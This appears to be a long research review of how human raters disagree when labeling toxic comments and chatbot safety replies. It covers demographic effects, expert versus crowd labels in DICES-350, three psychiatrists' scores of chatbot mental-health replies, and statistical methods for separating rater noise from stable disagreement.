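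Grouping raters by moral values gave mixed results. Davani and colleagues sorted raters into six clusters by their answers to the questionnaire, and alpha within clusters ranged from 0.07 to 0.18. Raters in the cluster with the highest alpha agreed with each other more than raters in any region did. Those in the cluster with the lowest alpha agreed less than raters in any region, and less with each other than with raters outside the cluster. General moral values seem much less informative about offensiveness ratings than beliefs about race are about ratings of anti-Black posts.

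The paper also lists comments that divided the regions evenly. Most raters in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania found a comment about transgender athletes offensive, but most in the other four regions did not. Such examples are weak evidence of cultural differences. If people everywhere were split 50-50 on a comment, the eight regional majorities would still divide four to four about 27% of the time. A regional majority can also be based on as few as three people.

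Language may explain part of the regional variation. Raters could say that they did not understand a comment. Those in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in Sub-Saharan Africa and the region that includes China. People in mostly English-speaking countries are unlikely to have understood English comments less well, so perhaps raters elsewhere were more reluctant to admit confusion and guessed instead.

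### Do demographics predict one person's label?

The ecological fallacy is the error of inferring what an individual thinks or does from a group average. If White raters are more likely on average to call African American English toxic, it doesn't follow that a particular White rater will. Group averages can reasonably inform a guess about an individual, but they may hardly improve it.

The largest dataset for testing how much rater demographics matter comes from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021). In that study, 17,280 Americans rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. Each person rated 20 comments, and each comment had five raters. The researchers oversampled comments that were likely to divide people.

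With other characteristics held constant, raters who identified as LGBTQ+ had 1.64 times the odds of calling a comment toxic. If another rater had a 40% chance of doing so, an otherwise similar LGBTQ+ rater would have a 52% chance. This gap is much larger than the one between the LGBTQ and control pools in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, possibly because Kumar and colleagues did not exclude raters who failed to match a set of correct answers. Raters who had been harassed were also more likely to call comments toxic, while those who often saw others targeted had 0.78 times the odds, perhaps because they had become used to it.

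Kumar and colleagues then tried to adapt Perspective, Jigsaw's automatic toxicity scorer, to different users by changing the score above which a comment counts as toxic. Setting a separate cutoff for each demographic group improved accuracy by 22%, and setting one for each person improved it by 86%. Group cutoffs therefore produced only about a quarter of the gain from individual cutoffs. The test is limited, because a cutoff can reflect how readily someone sees toxicity but not which kinds of comment they object to.

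*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested demographics more directly on 111,780 of these ratings from 5,002 people. The researchers trained a language model to predict whether each person would call a comment toxic. The basic version had a separate component for each rater, which learned from that person's other labels. A second version added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation, one characteristic at a time. For a third version, they assigned people to groups at random to check whether any improvement came merely from making the model larger.

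Some results in the table are macro F1 scores, which measure accuracy out of 100 and give equal weight to the toxic and non-toxic labels.

| Raters | Individual labels only | Plus real groups | Plus random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Aged 25–34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |

Real demographic groups did no better than random ones, and the difference was not significant for any characteristic. But the model already had about 17 labels from each person on average, so it may have learned from them anything that age or gender could have added. The experiment shows that demographics add little when a person's own labels are available, but it doesn't show whether they help predict a new person's labels. It also didn't include race or combinations of characteristics.

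A later study by some of the same researchers filled these gaps. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Llama 3 on five datasets, including DICES-350 and the offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN. Some versions were given only the text, while others were also given the rater's age, gender, race and education, the rater's ID number, or both.

When the model had seen other labels from the same raters, demographics improved its predictions slightly and ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID numbers made no further difference. For raters the model had not seen before, demographics hardly helped. Testing on new raters is a fairer way to check whether group membership predicts an individual's label, because the model can't use that person's earlier ratings.

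The researchers found that demographics had helped with familiar raters mostly when a rater's combination of characteristics was unique in the dataset. If only one rater is a multiracial man in his early forties with a college degree, his profile identifies him, and the model can learn his habits without learning anything about the groups he belongs to. For people with common profiles, demographics gave no consistent or substantial improvement. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, which is that people with rare profiles may have had experiences that affect their ratings more.

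The small number of people weakens the test with new raters. The model was trained on ratings from only 183 people for offensiveness and 86 for safety, so many groups had few raters. Groups could differ slightly on average, in the way Pei and Jurgens report, but by too little for the model to detect or the accuracy score to show.

Other researchers have found a larger role for demographics. Orlikowski and colleagues report that Fleisig and colleagues (2023) predicted individual ratings better when they added demographics to the text, but worse when they added rater ID numbers. Gordon and colleagues (2022) also improved predictions with demographics, but their full model, which included individual raters, did substantially better. It isn't clear why these results conflict, though the datasets and the design of the models probably both matter.

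Agreement scores from the Kumar corpus are consistent with a weaker role for demographics. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) calculated agreement by gender and political affiliation on 5,000 of its comments. Alpha was 0.28 among Democrats, 0.29 among independents and 0.19 among Republicans, while agreement between each group and everyone else ranged from 0.24 to 0.27. Republicans therefore agreed less with each other than with other people. Each comment had only five raters, so few pairs came from the same group and the exact differences are uncertain.

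### When a small gap matters

Demographics can matter even if they barely predict individual labels, because a majority label depends on the group's average. Suppose 47% of one group and 53% of another consider a comment toxic. Knowing a rater's group would barely help us guess their label. But a majority of five raters would call the comment toxic 44% of the time if all five came from the first group, and 56% if they came from the second. With 101 raters, the figures would be 27% and 73%. A platform that applies such labels to millions of comments could treat many borderline ones differently depending on whom it recruited.

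This concern is most serious when a group is the target of the content, since its members bear the consequences if a filter misses an attack on them. Several findings support it. Black raters found anti-Black posts somewhat more offensive than White raters did, and the African American and LGBTQ pools were more likely than the control pool to find identity attacks and threats in comments. In D3CODE, raters from different regions disagreed more about comments that mentioned social groups than about other comments. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* also argues that people who are likely targets are best placed to label such comments. That argument relies on their knowledge of what the comments mean and how they hurt, so it would still apply if their average ratings differed only slightly from those of other raters.

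But belonging to a group doesn't always change how people rate content about it, as the results for African American English show. The prediction experiments don't establish how common such cases are. Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) would expect demographics to improve predictions more when the comments are about the groups in the model. An average over all toxic comments can hide a large effect on a few of them. Testing their expectation would require a corpus in which many members of a group rate content about that group, with some of those raters held out of training.

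### Beliefs and experience

The argument against relying on demographics is that they only indirectly indicate what people believe and have experienced. A Black conservative and a Black liberal may rate the same post very differently, and a recruitment quota for race doesn't distinguish between them. Sap and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for this because they measured beliefs and demographics in the same people. Kumar and colleagues found that experience of harassment still mattered after controlling for demographics. According to Orlikowski and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues (2024) also found, in a study of sexism and misogyny, that attitudes related to the topic mattered more than demographics.

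Beliefs and experiences vary with demographics. In the US, political views differ by race and gender, and gay people are more likely than straight people to have faced homophobic abuse. If a group finds certain comments more harmful because of its experiences, recruiting from that group will bring in people with those experiences, along with many who lack them. A short questionnaire would be more precise, as Sap and colleagues suggest, but a researcher has to know in advance which beliefs to ask about. D3CODE's raters answered 36 questions about moral values, and the resulting clusters were not consistently better than regions at identifying people who agreed.

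Rater ID numbers help predict labels, but this is weaker evidence that beliefs matter than it may seem. A rater's past labels help predict new ones if the rater has stable views about hate speech, but also if they always avoid the ends of the scale or think "offensive" just means "contains swearing".

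## Do experts agree more than crowd workers?

Expertise alone doesn't seem to make raters agree about harm. In DICES-350, Google's safety specialists and the majority of crowd raters gave different labels to about a third of the conversations. Three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies about mental health agreed with each other no better than many crowds do. Medical experts agree much more on narrow questions that they can answer from the text.

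### How Google's specialists labeled DICES

The expert labels in DICES-350 come from Google employees who write the guidelines for safety raters and oversee safety tests. According to Aroyo and colleagues, one expert labeled each conversation and gave a reason, and a pool of five experts then verified the label. An expert verifying a label may accept a colleague's choice for a borderline conversation even if they would have chosen differently themselves. DICES contains only the final expert label, so it can be used to measure how far the experts differed from the crowd but not from each other.

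*All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) compared the expert labels with the majority labels of the 104 crowd raters.

| | Expert: safe | Expert: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority: safe | 46% | 30% | 76% |
| Crowd majority: unsafe | 4% | 20% | 24% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The labels differed on 119 conversations, or 34%. With these totals, chance agreement is 50%, so the 66% raw agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.32.

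Most of this disagreement comes from different thresholds. The experts called half of the conversations unsafe and the crowd majority called 24% unsafe, so the two would have differed on 26% of conversations even if the experts had flagged everything the crowd flagged. They agreed better on which conversations were worse. Only 4% of all conversations were unsafe for the crowd and safe for the experts, compared with the roughly 12% expected if the crowd had picked its 24% at random.

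The majority rule explains part of the difference in thresholds. A conversation counts as safe even if 45% of the crowd called it unsafe, so unsafe labels are rarer among the majority labels (24%) than among the individual ones (33%). Still, it's surprising that the crowd flagged fewer replies than the experts, because a single "yes" was enough to make a crowd rater's label unsafe.

Wang and colleagues also compared the experts with individual crowd raters and found a score of 0.20 on the chance-corrected measure of agreement between groups that *GRASP* used. Crowd raters of the same age group or gender had an alpha of 0.16 to 0.19 among themselves, so a crowd rater agreed with the expert label about as well as with another crowd rater. Scores by demographic group ranged from 0.16 for White raters to 0.23 for millennials, but the differences may be due to chance.

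### The disputed conversations

The experts cited bias as a reason much more often than the crowd did. They cited bias based on inherited attributes, such as race, 24.6% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the crowd, and bias related to gender or sexuality 11.5% of the time, compared with 2.8%. Both gaps were wider on the disputed conversations. The crowd more often objected to harmful advice or to replies in which the chatbot put up with abuse from the user.

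In one conversation, a user asked why Asian people are "so scrawny". The chatbot answered that it might not be the best one to ask, and asked why the user wanted to know. The experts rated the reply unsafe because of bias, but 70 of the 104 crowd raters called it safe. The chatbot neither endorsed the stereotype nor objected to it, and a rater could reasonably base a judgment on either fact.

The experts also called a cheerful exchange about Fourth of July fireworks unsafe because it discussed regulated goods. A crowd rater who didn't know Google's rules had little reason to object, especially since firework laws vary between US states. Agreement between the crowd and the experts was lowest for breaches of company policy, at 0.13, compared with 0.31 for harmful content and 0.40 for political affiliation. Both groups cited policy at similar rates, but for different conversations.

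Wang and colleagues argue that specialists are experts in the company's policies, while crowd raters know from experience what hurts people like them. This explanation fits the fireworks example but fits the results for bias less well, because the specialists cited bias far more often than the diverse crowd, which should have been good at recognizing it. However, a majority vote can hide a minority who saw the problem, and about a third of the crowd did not call the "scrawny" reply safe.

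The study also examined whether low agreement on some topics came from ambiguous conversations or from a consistent difference between experts and crowd workers. The researchers measured how much the share of crd workers who answered "unsafe" varied between conversations on the same topic. The share varied widely for personal insults but less for gender and sexism, where the agreement score between crowd workers and experts was only 0.08. The researchers concluded that ambiguity and random noise don't explain the disagreement over gender and sexism.

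This doesn't follow. If every conversation about sexism had split the crowd 35 to 65, the share would not have varied, but the raters would still have disagreed about each one. Ambiguity could be ruled out only if nearly all the raters agreed about each conversation.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had several experts independently rate the same chatbot replies. The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, addiction or an eating disorder. They varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90 messages.

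Three psychiatrists then scored all 360 replies on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model wrote each one. Before scoring, they spent 90 minutes going over the rubric and discussing practice ratings. The table shows each psychiatrist's average score, the ICC for a single rater, and alpha.

| Factor | A | B | C | ICC | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 | −0.203 |
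| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 | 0.209 |

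By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raises the range only to 0.22–0.56. The ICCs are probably low partly because most of the replies were fairly good, with harm averages close to the top of the scale. ICC falls when there is little real variation between items, much as kappa falls when harm is rare.

Psychiatrists also disagree about patients they have met in person. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. A rater who sees only one message and one reply has much less information.

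For each topic, the researchers measured disagreement as the average distance of the scores from their mean. Disagreement was largest for replies that might reinforce hallucinations (0.602), support suicidal thoughts (0.598) or support self-harm (0.566), and smallest for replies about ADHD (0.461). The gap between suicide and ADHD is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26). Each topic had only nine user messages, with four replies to each, so a few difficult messages could have produced the gap. The results suggest that psychiatrists don't agree more when the stakes are higher, but are weak evidence that psychiatrists agree less.

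### How a strict rater makes alpha negative

Suppose two raters score 100 replies. The lenient one gives half of them a 4 and the other half a 5. The strict one scores every reply two points lower. They agree perfectly on which replies are better, but alpha is about −0.59.

Alpha is negative here because of how it estimates chance disagreement. Two ratings of the same reply always come from different people, so they differ by two points, and the observed disagreement is 2², or 4. To estimate chance disagreement, alpha pairs up ratings at random from the whole pool. About half of these pairs come from the same person and don't include the two-point gap, so their average squared difference is only 2.51. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4/2.51, or about −0.59. If we added two points to each of the strict rater's scores, alpha would be 1.

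When $k$ raters score a large number of items and disagreement is the squared distance, the general formula is approximately

$$\alpha \approx \frac{I - R/(k-1)}{I + R + E}$$

where $I$ is the variance between items, $R$ is the variance between the raters' averages, and $E$ is the remaining variance. Alpha falls below zero when $R/(k-1)$ is larger than $I$.

This is almost certainly what happened with the boundaries factor. Rater C's average was 2.13 and rater A's was 3.82, so $R$ is about 0.55 and $R/2$ is about 0.27. Based on the ICC and the published score distributions, $I$ was probably about 0.10. Putting these rough values into the formula gives an alpha of about −0.19, close to the published −0.203. If we first subtracted each psychiatrist's average from their scores, agreement would rise to about 0.28.

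Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha differently, writing that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. But the positive ICC suggests that the psychiatrists ranked the replies slightly alike, rather than in opposite orders. The researchers also point out that C gave a 2 for boundaries to 96% of the replies that A scored 4. But C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies, including 89% of those that A did not score 4, so the 96% adds little support for their interpretation.

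In other expert panels too, a gap between correlation and alpha can be a sign that some raters are stricter than others. In *MedTutor* (2026), three radiologists rated search keywords that an AI teaching system had chosen. Their scores had a correlation of 0.71 and were within one point of each other 80% of the time, but alpha was only 0.34.

### Measurement error or different outlooks?

After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and found that each had a different outlook. Psychiatrist A put safety first, asking "could this hurt someone?" about each reply, and gave good scores to replies that passed this test even if they offered little else. B cared most about whether the reply would lead the user to seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure. C stressed culture and context, because a chatbot can't know who the user is or what help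 is available.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects a principled difference between clinical outlooks rather than measurement error. Their best evidence is that the differences mostly ran in one direction. Rater A gave a higher score than rater C in 52% of comparisons and a lower score in 15%, whereas random errors would have gone both ways about equally often.

C's reason for giving low boundaries scores also fits those scores. C said that only replies that reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional earned a high grade, and was surprised that so few did. For A, it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy. C's explanation makes careless work unlikely here, though giving nearly every item the same score is often a sign of it.

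But a steady difference between raters may come from an unclear rubric rather than from different values. The rubric describes a 2 for boundaries as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 as a clear statement of the chatbot's role along with a recommendation to see a professional when needed. Many replies probably contained no disclaimer but did recommend a professional and didn't overstep, so they fit half of each description. C may have followed the words "no disclaimer", while A gave more weight to the recommendation. In the interviews, the two expressed different views on what a chatbot should say, but a clearer rule might still have led them to give the same scores.

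The case for three coherent outlooks also depends partly on a misreading of the harm scores. Jafari and colleagues write that C saw the most harm in the replies, because C gave the highest scores for severity and likelihood of harm. But on both scales a 5 means no harm, so C saw the least. C could still be consistent, since a reply can be harmless and inadequate. In the interview, C described harm as often "a missed opportunity" to direct someone to help. If C instead read the scales backwards, the high scores would be the kind of error that the researchers rule out.

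Strictness also can't explain most of the disagreement on other factors. For active listening, the psychiatrists' three averages were at most 0.4 points apart, and these differences account for no more than about a fifth of the variance in scores, compared with roughly two thirds for boundaries. On active listening, the psychiatrists mostly disagreed about which replies were better. This could come from their outlooks, different readings of the user's message, or rater noise. The study can't measure rater noise because each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, as Jafari and colleagues acknowledge.

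The interviews are not enough to fill this gap. The researchers held them after the ratings to explain patterns in the scores, so the psychiatrists may have given good reasons for scores they first chose on impulse. With only one person per outlook, we also can't separate the effect of putting safety first from the effect of psychiatrist A's other traits. Some of their comments even suggest that the content was ambiguous. B explained that raters have to imagine the user, and said, "I might imagine a different person than you do."

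A larger panel would make the average score more reliable, although the researchers doubt it would help. If a single psychiatrist's score has an ICC of 0.20, the average of 20 psychiatrists' scores has a reliability of about 0.83 under the Spearman–Brown formula, which would be enough to rank replies fairly consistently. But a developer would still have to decide whether a chatbot must remind a suicidal user that it isn't a doctor, because the average would not settle that.

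### Narrower questions for experts

Recent medical studies report a wide range of agreement among experts. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) had two experts judge each item in a test of systems that look up documents before answering medical questions. In *MedPRMBench* (2026), physicians marked which steps in a chain of medical reasoning contained errors. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) had eight physicians judge whether a clinical choice promotes a given value, violates it or is neutral.

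| Source | What the experts judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* | Pairs of references and passages | 0.93 (alpha) |
| *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* | Whether a passage supports a statement | 0.76 (alpha) |
| *MedPRMBench* | Which steps contain errors | 0.69 (Cohen) |
| *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* | Whether a choice promotes or violates a value | 0.53 (alpha) |
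| *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* | Whether a statement is factually correct | 0.51 (alpha) |
| *MedTutor* | Whether search keywords are appropriate | 0.34 (alpha) |
| Jafari and colleagues | Quality and safety of a reply | −0.20 to 0.21 (alpha) |

The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the answer scales and the mix of items differ. But within the study of document lookup, experts agreed most when they could find the answer by comparing two texts. They agreed much less when they had to decide from their own knowledge whether a statement was true, which the researchers attribute to differences in clinical background and experience.

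The physicians who judged values had an advantage over the psychiatrists because they had helped build or approve the cases. Two of them still chose the same tag only 59% of the time. Most disagreements seem to have involved the neutral tag, and about 17% were between "promotes" and "violates".

The 0.69 for finding errors is probably higher than it would be for physicians working from scratch. An automated system had already proposed which steps were wrong, so two physicians who accepted its proposal matched on every step, even if neither would have found those errors alone.

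*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) is closer in subject to the work of Jafari and colleagues. Three clinicians rated how safely chatbots handled simulated conversations about suicide risk. The study reports agreement scores of 0.76 to 0.81 between the clinicians and an automated judge. This is only weak evidence that clinicians can apply a shared standard to suicide risk more consistently than the three psychiatrists did, because the scores don't measure how far the clinicians agreed with each other.

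None of these medical panels had crowd workers rate the same items, so the low scores for the psychiatrists don't show that a crowd would have done as well. A direct test would need a dataset like DICES in which several specialists label every conversation independently.

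## How much of the disagreement is rater noise?

In two small studies, raters who saw the same hateful or offensive texts again after two weeks or more changed about a quarter of their labels. By the calculation explained below, this inconsistency accounts for roughly 70 to 80% of the disagreement between raters in those studies. That estimate is very uncertain because it comes from 38 people and 146 texts. The inconsistency includes hesitation over borderline texts as well as careless mistakes.

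### Why one rating per person is not enough

Suppose two raters label 100 chatbot replies and differ on 30. They may have firm, opposite opinions about those 30. Or they may think alike about all 100, but each has an 18% chance of giving the other answer on any reply, through a slip or a moment's doubt. That would also produce about 30 differences, so the labels would look much the same in either case. If both people labeled the replies again, raters with firm opinions would repeat every label, while raters who waver would each change about 30.

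Adding more raters doesn't help separate noise from stable disagreement if each person rates an item only once. If 60 of 100 raters call a reply unsafe, 60 may firmly believe it is unsafe and 40 firmly believe it is safe, or each of the 100 may have a 60% chance of calling it unsafe. Single ratings of many items also show how much more often some DICES raters reported harm than others, but not how many of a person's 350 labels would change on another day.

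Repeat ratings make it possible to separate the two parts. Let rater $j$ call an item unsafe with probability $p_j$ on each fresh judgment. Someone with a firm opinion has a $p_j$ of 0 or 1, and someone who is completely undecided has a $p_j$ of 0.5. Raters contradict themselves by answering "unsafe" and then "safe", or the other way round, so the chance of this is $2p_j(1-p_j)$. Raters $j$ and $k$ disagree with probability

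$$p_j(1-p_k) + p_k(1-p_j) = p_j + p_k - 2p_jp_k$$

The average of their chances of contradicting themselves is $p_j + p_k - p_j^2 - p_k^2$. Subtracting this from the chance of disagreement leaves $p_j^2 - 2p_jp_k + p_k^2$, which is $(p_j - p_k)^2$. Therefore

$$\text{disagreement} = \text{average self-contradiction} + (p_j - p_k)^2$$

The same equation holds for averages over many items and pairs of raters. If raters contradict themselves on 12% of items on average and pairs of raters differ on 30%, inconsistency accounts for 12/30, or 40%, of the disagreement. The other 18 percentage points come from stable differences between the raters.

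This doesn't mean that disagreement would fall by 40% if raters became perfectly consistent. Noise also makes people agree by accident, as when someone who usually calls a reply safe clicks "unsafe" and happens to match a stricter rater. Suppose everyone has a usual answer to each item and departs from it equally often. If $r$ is the rate of self-contradiction, two people with the same usual answer disagree with probability $r$, and two people with opposite usual answers disagree with probability $1-r$. If raters disagree on a share $D$ of items, their usual answers differ on a share

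$$D^* = \frac{D - r}{1 - 2r}$$

In the example, this is 0.18/0.76, or 24%. Perfect consistency would reduce disagreement from 30% to 24%, or by about a fifth.

The squared gap also includes stable differences between raters that don't come from their values. Suppose one rater never makes a mistake and another wrongly calls 28% of safe replies unsafe. They disagree on 28% of safe replies, always because of the second rater's mistakes. Yet more than a quarter of that disagreement counts as a stable difference, because the second rater is consistently more careless. A rater who always reads the scale backwards would also add to the squared gap.

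### Memory and changes of mind

The calculation assumes that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on the first and that $p_j$ stays the same for both. If a rater recognizes an item and repeats the earlier answer, the first assumption fails and the rater looks more consistent than he or she is, so the study underestimates noise.

For *Consistency is Key* (2025), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported self-consistency. More than half of these were about machine translation, and only one was about abusive language. Where the timing was clear, most showed the repeated items in the same session. Two papers tested different intervals, and in both, raters became less consistent as the interval grew.

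A change of mind has the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues point out that beliefs about toxicity evolve, so a person who labels a comment differently much later may have meant both answers. Raters can also learn from the task itself. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), a study of how people recognize attempts at social influence, had raters label the same texts before and after the main task, so their changed labels can reflect growing skill as well as noise. If all raters learned between two rounds that a word is a slur, they could contradict their earlier labels on every post that contains it while agreeing perfectly with each other in each round.

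### Repeat ratings of hateful and offensive texts

In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), German speakers fluent in English judged whether 96 short texts were hateful. Half of the texts were in English and half in German. Two to eight weeks later, the same people judged them again, with half of the texts now in the other language. The researchers gave them a short definition of hateful language but left room for their own opinions.

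When the 22 people in the main analysis rated a text again, they gave the same label 74.5% of the time, for a kappa of 0.49. Two different raters agreed on 64.2% of texts. Raters therefore disagreed with themselves 25.5% of the time and with each other 35.8% of the time, so inconsistency within raters accounts for about 71% of the disagreement between them. This share is uncertain because there were only 22 people and their self-consistency varied widely. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 90%.

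Switching languages didn't make raters less consistent. They repeated 76.9% of their labels when the language changed and 72.3% when it stayed the same. Abercrombie and colleagues did not expect this difference, and it may be due to chance. Consistency also didn't decline further between two and eight weeks, although few raters waited much longer than the two-week minimum.

One rater repeated only 20% of their labels. On a yes-or-no question, someone flipping a coin should repeat about half, so indecision or inattention alone can't explain this. The researchers shuffled the order of the two answers, so perhaps the rater confused them in one of the rounds. Without this rater, average self-consistency would still be only about 77%. Even the most consistent rater repeated only 91.6% of labels.

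The 2025 study used a similar design with 50 tweets that had divided earlier raters. Sixteen Americans labeled the tweets as offensive or not, and again two weeks later. They repeated 74.4% of their labels and agreed with each other on 68.3%, so their own inconsistency accounts for about 81% of their disagreement. Thirty people started the study, and those who completed both rounds of every task may have been more conscientious than average.

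The same people also did three other tasks, including judging whether one sentence follows from another, which many researchers consider more objective than judging offense. On that task, raters repeated 72.6% of their labels but agreed with each other on only 58.6% of items, so by the same method inconsistency accounts for just 66% of the disagreement. In this small sample, stable differences between raters explained a smaller share of the disagreement about offensiveness than about logic.

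### Estimating stable opinions about toxic comments

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) used much more data. Jigsaw's release of the Civil Comments corpus contains 100,696 repeat ratings, in which a rater labeled the same comment again. The researchers used these to estimate each rater's "primary label", the label the rater would choose most often if they judged the same comment attentively many times without remembering their earlier answers.

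They couldn't do this separately for every rater and comment, because hardly anyone had labeled the same comment more than twice. Instead, they sorted comments into 20 bands by the share of raters who had called them toxic, and calculated how often people in each band contradicted themselves. They then worked out the flip rate $f$, which is the chance that a single label differs from the rater's primary label. Two labels from the same person contradict each other when exactly one of them is a flip, so $r = 2f(1-f)$ and

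$$f = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 2r}}{2}$$

For comments that 55 to 60% of raters called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which implies a flip rate of about 18%. The flip rate averaged 12.2%, but is probably far lower for the plainly harmless comments that make up most of the corpus.

The final step is to correct the observed share of toxic labels, $p$, for flips in both directions:

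$$p^* = \frac{p - f}{1 - 2f}$$

If six of ten raters call a comment toxic and the flip rate is 18%, correcting for the noise changes the split only from 60–40 to about 65–35. If all the raters had the same primary label and flipped 18% of the time, the split would be 82–18, so a 60–40 split requires a real division of opinion.

Gordon and colleagues then asked how well an ideal automatic filter could match the raters if it always chose the majority label. On ROC AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.697 against the individual labels and 0.734 against the estimated primary labels. Most of the gap to a perfect score therefore remained after the correction. Only 49% of the stable "toxic" opinions were about comments that the majority also considered toxic.

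The table shows the two calculations from the start of this section, applied to these results. The Civil Comments row is based on a comment that 60% of raters call toxic, so two raters picked at random disagree about it 48% of the time.

| Ratings | Self-contradiction | Disagreement between raters | Share due to inconsistency | Disagreement between usual answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 12% | 30% | 40% | 24% |
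| Hateful texts, 2023 | 25.5% | 35.8% | 71% | 21% |
| Offensive tweets, 2025 | 25.6% | 31.7% | 81% | 13% |
| Divided comment, Civil Comments | 29.1% | 48% | 61% | 45% |

Inconsistency accounts for more than half of the disagreement in each of the three real cases. But if raters were perfectly consistent, disagreement would fall by more than half for the offensive tweets and hardly at all for the divided comment. The first two studies cover texts on which raters split in all kinds of proportions, while the last row covers one comment that divides people almost evenly.

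The last column is also the least certain, because it assumes that all raters depart from their usual answer equally often. The divided comment would show the same 60–40 split and 29% self-contradiction rate if 58% of its raters had no real opinion and answered at random, 31% always called it toxic, and 11% never did. In that case, most raters with an opinion would call the comment toxic, and the rest would have no primary label to find. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that some raters might accept either answer.

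More than two ratings per person would help distinguish these groups, and the corpus has 2,662 cases in which someone labeled the same comment at least three times. The researchers treated the most frequent of these labels as the true primary label and checked whether their correction moved single labels closer to it. The correction closed 27% of the gap in accuracy and 36% of the gap in ROC AUC, so it removes some of the noise but leaves much of it.

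For datasets without repeat ratings, the researchers also tried a statistical model that predicts each person's labels from patterns across all raters, and counted its wrong predictions as flips. In a collection of web pages rated for adult content, this gave an average flip rate of 22.6%, compared with 5.4% from repeat ratings. The researchers note that such a model does badly with people with consistent but unusual views. The method therefore counts some sincere minority opinions as noise.

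### What about chatbot replies?

All these repeat ratings are for posts and comments. DICES and the psychiatrists' study have only one rating per person and item, so self-consistency can't be measured in either. The nearest comparison that Abercrombie and colleagues cite is *ConvAbuse*, which covers abusive language in conversations with chatbots. Its raters agreed with their own earlier labels at a kappa of 0.89, far above the 0.49 for hateful texts, but they were experts who worked under closer supervision. Abusive language is also easier to spot than, say, a wrong dose of medicine.

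Pairs of DICES-350 raters disagreed on a conversation's overall label about 44% of the time. If the raters contradicted themselves as often as the raters of hateful texts did, inconsistency would account for 58% of this disagreement; if they did so on only 10% of conversations, it would account for 23%. Answering 16 questions per reply gave DICES raters more chances to make mistakes, but the large differences in how often they reported harm suggest that a sizeable part of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between raters. Having some of them rate 50 conversations a second time would have narrowed the range considerably.

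### Filters for careless raters

Without repeat ratings, researchers have to look for indirect signs of carelessness. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 DICES-350 raters for reasons that included rushing and giving uniform labels. Both are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but a person may work fast because the replies seem obviously harmless, and someone who objects only to direct threats could honestly call nearly every conversation safe.

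A uniform set of labels is particularly hard to interpret in DICES. Raters answer 16 questions about each conversation, so someone who clicked "yes", "no" or "unsure" at random would choose at least one "yes" in more than 99% of conversations and look like an extremely strict rater. The answers to the separate questions would help to tell the two apart, since a strict rater should object more to threats than to small talk.

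The 2023 study used eight HateCheck sentences with obvious answers as attention checks, and kept only the 22 of 28 raters who got all of them right. Including the other six made little difference to the scores, so the inconsistency didn't come mainly from people who failed the checks. The person who repeated only 20% of their labels passed all the checks. Attention checks can catch people who aren't reading, but not careful readers who hesitate over harder texts.

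Requiring perfect answers can also exclude attentive people. HateCheck's trained raters got roughly 1.5% of sentences wrong, by the estimate given earlier. At that rate, 11% of attentive raters would get at least one of eight sentences wrong, or about three in a group of 28.

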